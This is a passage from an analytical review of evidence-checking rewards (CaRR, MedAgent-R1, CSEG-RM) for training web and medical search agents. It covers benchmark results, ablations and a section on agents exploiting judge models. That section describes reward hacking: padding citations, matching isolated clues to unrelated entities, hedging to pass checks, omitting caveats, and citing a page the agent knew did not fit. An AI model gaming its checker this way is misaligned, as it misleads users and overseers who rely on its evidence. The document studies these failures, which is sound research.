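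Checking evidence also improved accuracy in the browsing experiments. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent scored 17.5% on BrowseComp with CaRR and 14.7% with an outcome reward. Their 30-billion-parameter agent scored 24.8% with CaRR and 18.9% with an outcome reward. Given the benchmark's size, the larger agent's gain is about 3.6 standard errors and the smaller agent's is just under two. Both agents also gained at least five points on each of the other three benchmarks.

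The gains were smaller at the training limit of 64,000 tokens, where CaRR raised the larger agent's average accuracy across the four benchmarks by 2.6 points, compared with 6.0 at the longer limit. Checking every clue can expose a wrong candidate, which helps more when the agent has tokens left to look for another.

The evidence improved less than one might expect from the accuracy figures. On the BrowseComp questions that all versions of the larger agent solved, the CaRR agent's cited pages supported 6.6 of 10.1 conditions on average, compared with 5.3 after outcome-only training and 6.2 before reinforcement learning. The CaRR agent linked 5.2 conditions to the answer, compared with 4.0 and 4.5. Much of its improvement over outcome-only training thus comes from avoiding the decline that outcome-only training caused. Even with a reward for linking conditions, the agent failed to link almost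 half of them. These counts use the same criteria as the reward, so they are likely to show CaRR at its best.

Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in medicine. With their full reward, 4.7% of claims were unsupported, compared with 31.8% after outcome-only training. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 75.1% and 74.6%. The match with the physicians' list of evidence rose from 58.7 to 82.6, which suggests that the agent did not pass the gate simply by making fewer claims. Results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter version, with 4.3% and 30.5% of claims unsupported. On open-ended patient consultations, the safety score was 13.2 points higher than after outcome-only training.

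The medical agent's accuracy probably improved so little because the agent could already answer many exam questions from memory, which left few wrong answers for better evidence to correct.

With CSEG-RM as the reward, the mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19 over 200 training steps. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored one answer to each of 512 questions before training and one after.

| First failed check | Answers before | Answers after |
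|---|---|---|
| 1: no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2: only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3: only one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4: disagreement overlooked | 63 | 110 |
| 5: agreement or disagreement poorly reported | 53 | 123 |
| 6: sources poorly weighed | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

Most of the rise could come from the model learning to cite at all. Before training, the answers that passed check 1 had an average label of 3.88. If the additional answers that passed it after training had matched this average, the overall mean would have reached 3.77, about two-thirds of the way to 4.19. Zhao and colleagues are right that the gain isn't only from citation format, since the average among answers that passed check 1 also rose, from 3.88 to 4.32, but this improvement is much smaller than the headline figure.

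The count of overlooked disagreements rose from 63 to 110 because more answers reached check 4. The share of those answers that failed the check fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. Among answers that reached check 3, the share with only one evidence root fell from 43% to 35%. The model became somewhat better at citing independent sources, but hardly better at acknowledging disagreement. The study did not measure whether the answers became more or less accurate, so it is unclear whether these improvements came with a loss of accuracy.

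### Which parts of the rewards mattered

Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller agent with different weights and with parts of the reward changed. The table gives accuracy in percent at 128,000 tokens.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (weight 0) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
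| Weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| Weight 0.3, no naming step | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Weight 0.3, no connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Weight 0.3, evidence bonus for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Raising the weight to 0.5 hardly changed the BrowseComp score but lowered the GAIA score by nearly eight points. The team suggests that too large a weight distracts the agent from finding the right answer. This is plausible, but the team does not report how much scores vary between training runs, so the differences between neighbouring weights may be partly due to chance.

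The worst change was to reward wrong answers for their evidence. On a hard question, seven attempts might run out of space and get no reward, while the eighth reaches a wrong answer with some supported facts. The eighth attempt has the only positive reward in its group, so its advantage is about +2.65, however small the bonus is. Such groups are common early in training, so the agent learns to gather facts around a wrong answer.

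MedAgent-R1's reward also gives wrong answers credit for supported claims, apparently without this harm. This is probably because the medical agent already answered about 70% of its questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so most groups contained some correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing only the gate raised the share of unsupported claims from 4.7% to 12.8%. The support term alone therefore accounts for most of the reduction from 31.8%, and the gate accounts for the rest. The team calls the gate necessary, which is fair if the aim is a rate below 5%.

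The support term seems to matter even more for how much of the important evidence the agent reports. The match with the physicians' list was only 65.3 when the gate was kept but the term's weight was cut from 0.5 to 0.1, compared with 74.2 when the gate was removed and the weight stayed at 0.5. Neither part of the reward refers to that list. The match probably improved because the physicians wrote their claims from documents in the same collection, so an agent that stays close to its search results is more likely to make the same points.

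### Whether agents learn to persuade the judge

A reward that checks evidence loses the outcome reward's protection against persuasion. If a different explanation leads the judge model to accept one more fact or claim, the agent gets a higher reward even if the evidence is no better. WebGPT's human raters could be persuaded in the same way.

These judges have a much narrower task, though, because they decide whether a particular text supports a particular statement, while WebGPT's raters chose the answer they preferred overall. CaRR further limits the agent's influence by giving the judge only the facts and the page text, not the agent's explanation, when it decides on support. Confident wording in the explanation therefore cannot help. The agent can still affect the verdict by choosing which pages to cite and which names to give.

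An agent could exploit this by citing a great many pages, because the judge considers them together and each extra page might add support. Zhang and colleagues therefore count no more than twenty cited pages. The CaRR agent doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since it cited only 4.3 pages on average in their comparison on solved BrowseComp questions.

The connection check provides better evidence that agents exploit gaps in the reward. The team reports that without this check, agents learned to find people and places that satisfied isolated facts but had nothing to do with the answer, though it doesn't say how often. BrowseComp accuracy also fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. A drop of that size on one benchmark could be partly chance, but accuracy fell on the other three benchmarks too.

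MedAgent-R1's reward has a similar weakness, because it gives each claim the highest score among the results the claim cites. An agent could search widely and attach every result to every claim. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues subtract 0.0125 for each search, which is tiny compared with the reward for a correct answer. Removing the penalty raised the share of unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so either agents seldom try this strategy or the penalty does little to stop them. Because the penalty applies to searches rather than citations, an agent can cite every result of one search without a further penalty.

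The team looked for three other tricks:

- Searching for the expected answer to get a passage that repeats it. The similarity between queries and answers was 0.41, compared with 0.38 before reinforcement learning.
- Making vague claims that almost any passage would support. The agent named 2.3 medical entities per sentence, compared with 2.1 after outcome-only training.
- Copying the source. Overlap with the best-matching passage rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical text.

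None of these changes is large. But when the team doubled the weight on the support term to 1.0, the agent began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point. Hedged claims are easier to support, so this looks like a mild case of the agent wording its claims to satisfy the checker.

An agent can also mislead by omission even when every claim it makes passes the check. In the diabetes example, the fully trained agent found the trial report that the outcome-only agent had misquoted. Its summary cited the report and correctly stated that the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths, but left out the 14% reduction in major cardiovascular events. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats.

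One of Zhang and colleagues' success stories has a similar problem. After 54 rounds, the CaRR agent correctly answered the question about the multilingual spy, identifying her as Nadezhda Ulanovskaya and the journalist as Godfrey Blunden, an Australian. The question said that her husband had blown his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent noted in its reasoning that its source described a former acquaintance, not a group of officers, but decided it could cite the page anyway. The response also listed their daughter's plea of not guilty in a heading, but the text below it didn't mention a plea. The team presents this response as a complete solution. A careful judge should reject both conditions, but a hurried reader could easily believe that every clue had a source.

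### How far to trust the judges

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy on an agent that has learned from its verdicts. When the judge wrongly accepts a fact, the attempt earns a higher reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to the error, so errors that were rare at first can become common.

The 95.1% accuracy of CaRR's judge may not hold for an agent trained against it, because all ten trajectories in that check came from an agent that had never been rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes. The check also doesn't show how many of the judge's eight disagreements with people favoured the agent, which are the errors training would reinforce. Repeating the check on trajectories from the CaRR agent would take little work and be much more informative.

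Chen and colleagues ran this kind of check with judges that had played no part in the reward. GPT-5.5 found 4.7% of the fully trained agent's claims unsupported, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 5.2%. Two physicians reviewed 150 cited claims from each of the fully trained and outcome-only agents, and judged 5.2% of the fully trained agent's claims unsupported, compared with 29.9% of the outcome-only agent's. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these percentages are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. In a separate blind review of 200 questions, three physicians rated how well the cited evidence supported the claims. The fully trained agent averaged 4.32 out of 5 and the outcome-only agent 2.87. The physicians should have seen little improvement if the agent had mainly learned to exploit the entailment model's errors.

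CSEG-RM is probably the easiest of the three to fool, because it reads the agent's whole answer at every check and no reference answer limits what it can accept. Zhao and colleagues found two shortcuts that such a judge could learn. In early training data, about 81% of the examples that failed check 6 used emphatic or absolute language, so a judge could have learned to penalise tone instead of poor weighing of sources. An agent trained against that judge would have received higher rewards for sounding modest. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter could also identify 90.5% of the documents the team had added, with no false positives. The team made the tone neutral and matched the added documents to their surroundings before training the final judges.

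The team also describes a good test for persuasion. When all the retrieved support has one evidence root, a truthful answer can get a label of at most 3. A higher label must mean that the judge made a mistake or that the model learned to present copies as independent confirmation. Counting these higher labels before and after training would show whether the problem grew. But the team reports no result for this test, so it is unknown how much of the rise to 4.19 is inflated.

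Gemini's scores are some protection, because the model did not train against Gemini. But Gemini followed the same instructions as CSEG-RM, and the team used Gemini to screen constructed examples, so the two judges may miss some of the same errors.

### What each reward covers

None of the three rewards covers all five of the properties that an outcome reward misses.

| Property | CaRR | MedAgent-R1 | CSEG-RM |
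|---|---|---|---|
| Citation support | Partly: checks the question's facts against all cited pages together | Yes, for each claim in the evidence summary | Partly: mainly for the main claim |
| Coverage of the question's conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of sources | No | No | Yes, for the main claim |
| Treatment of contrary evidence | No | No | Yes, if the agent retrieved it |
| Whether the evidence led to the answer | No | No | No |

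A developer could combine the rewards, but each addition requires more judging and gives the agent more ways to exploit the reward. The CSEG-RM trial alone needed about 300,000 calls to the judge. CaRR also depends on questions that state all their conditions, which requests for reports seldom do. DR Tulu's question-specific rubrics are one substitute.

Reporting contrary evidence is the hardest behavior to reward well. Under CaRR, citing the newspaper notice that credits another architect could only lower the reward, because the judge might then decide that the pages don't fully support Dorrance. MedAgent-R1's gate would accept a summary with an accurate, cited sentence about the notice, but it would also accept one that left the notice out. CSEG-RM does reward mentioning the notice if it is among the retrieved pages.

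All three rewards miss the notice if the agent never retrieved it. In the CSEG-RM trial, the set of pages was fixed, so the model had no control over what was retrieved. An agent that searches for itself could learn to avoid conflicting evidence, because every conflict it finds adds requirements that its answer can fail. *EchoSpec* rewarded agents for finding a particular passage, but this was possible only because the researchers already knew which passage settled the question.
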